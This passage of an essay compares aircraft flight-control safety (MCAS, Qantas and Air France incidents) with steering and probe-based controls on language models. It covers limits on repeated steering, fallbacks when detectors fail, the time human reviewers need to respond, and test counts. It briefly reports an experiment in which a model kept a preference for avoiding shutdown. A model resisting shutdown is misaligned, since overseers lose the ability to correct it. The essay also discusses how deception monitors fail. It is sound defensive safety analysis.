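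Boeing's simulator tests suggest that developers should test a controller at the greatest strength it can reach, including through repeated pushes. A developer who tests one push at 5% and later allows four pushes at 10% has not tested the system that users will get. Under an equivalent of the MCAS rule on repetition, the controller would push once when the reading crosses the threshold and could push again only after the reading has clearly returned to normal.

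That rule may be too restrictive for language models. One push to an aircraft's stabilizer leaves the stabilizer in a new position, but later layers can cancel an edit to a model, and the model can return to its original behavior in the next sentence, so some steering works only if the system repeats it. The designer can still limit the total steering in each answer, then stop the answer or ask for a review if the controller reaches that limit without success.

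### A defined fallback

The designer has to specify what happens when the detectors disagree, a plausibility check fails, or the controller reaches its limit. Turning off the steering is a good fallback only if the unsteered model is acceptable in that situation. This worked for CLIP, which returned to its normal accuracy. But in Davaripour's experiment, the system kept the original answer when no edit qualified, so the model's preference for avoiding shutdown remained.

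The result of the FAA's test for MCAS therefore depends on what steering is used for. If steering only makes a chatbot's tone more consistent, the operator can switch it off after a fault. If the operator relies on it to stop a model from helping with a weapon, a fault should lead to a refusal or to another safeguard. Stopping can also cause damage, depending on the task. A chatbot can withhold an answer and do little damage, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable. For such an agent, the fallback might be to finish or undo the current step, give up its access and then wait.

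Sending the case to a person works only if that person can respond well in the time available. A reviewer who receives a 200-page transcript with the message "probe unreliable" is in a position similar to that of the Air France crew. Boeing's three-second assumption shows why developers should measure how reviewers respond instead of estimating it. They can insert simulated faults during normal operation and record how long reviewers take, what they decide and whether they understand why the system stopped.

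### What an aircraft sensor has and a feature lacks

An engineer can check whether an angle-of-attack sensor meets its specification by moving its vane to known positions and comparing the readings, and the installation procedure includes this test. After the Lion Air accident, the NTSB and Boeing deliberately installed a sensor with a 33° error, and KNKT reports that the sensor failed the test. Nobody can set a language model to a known amount of deception in the same way. Developers have to infer a feature's meaning from examples. They also have to repeat their tests after retraining the model, because retraining can change that meaning or move the threshold.

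Aircraft engineers also have failure rates from long experience with the same equipment. The ATSB counted three cases of the Qantas data fault in over 128 million hours of operation. The weakness in the computers' rule is known to have led to a pitch-down command only on the Qantas flight, in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. A developer would need about three million independent test cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a language-model controller fails in fewer than one case in a million. Those cases would have to resemble real use, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

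Language models have some practical advantages over aircraft. Developers can run the same prompt thousands of times with different sensor faults, with and without steering, without endangering anyone if the controller fails. They can also hold most answers for a second check before anyone sees them, while a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight.
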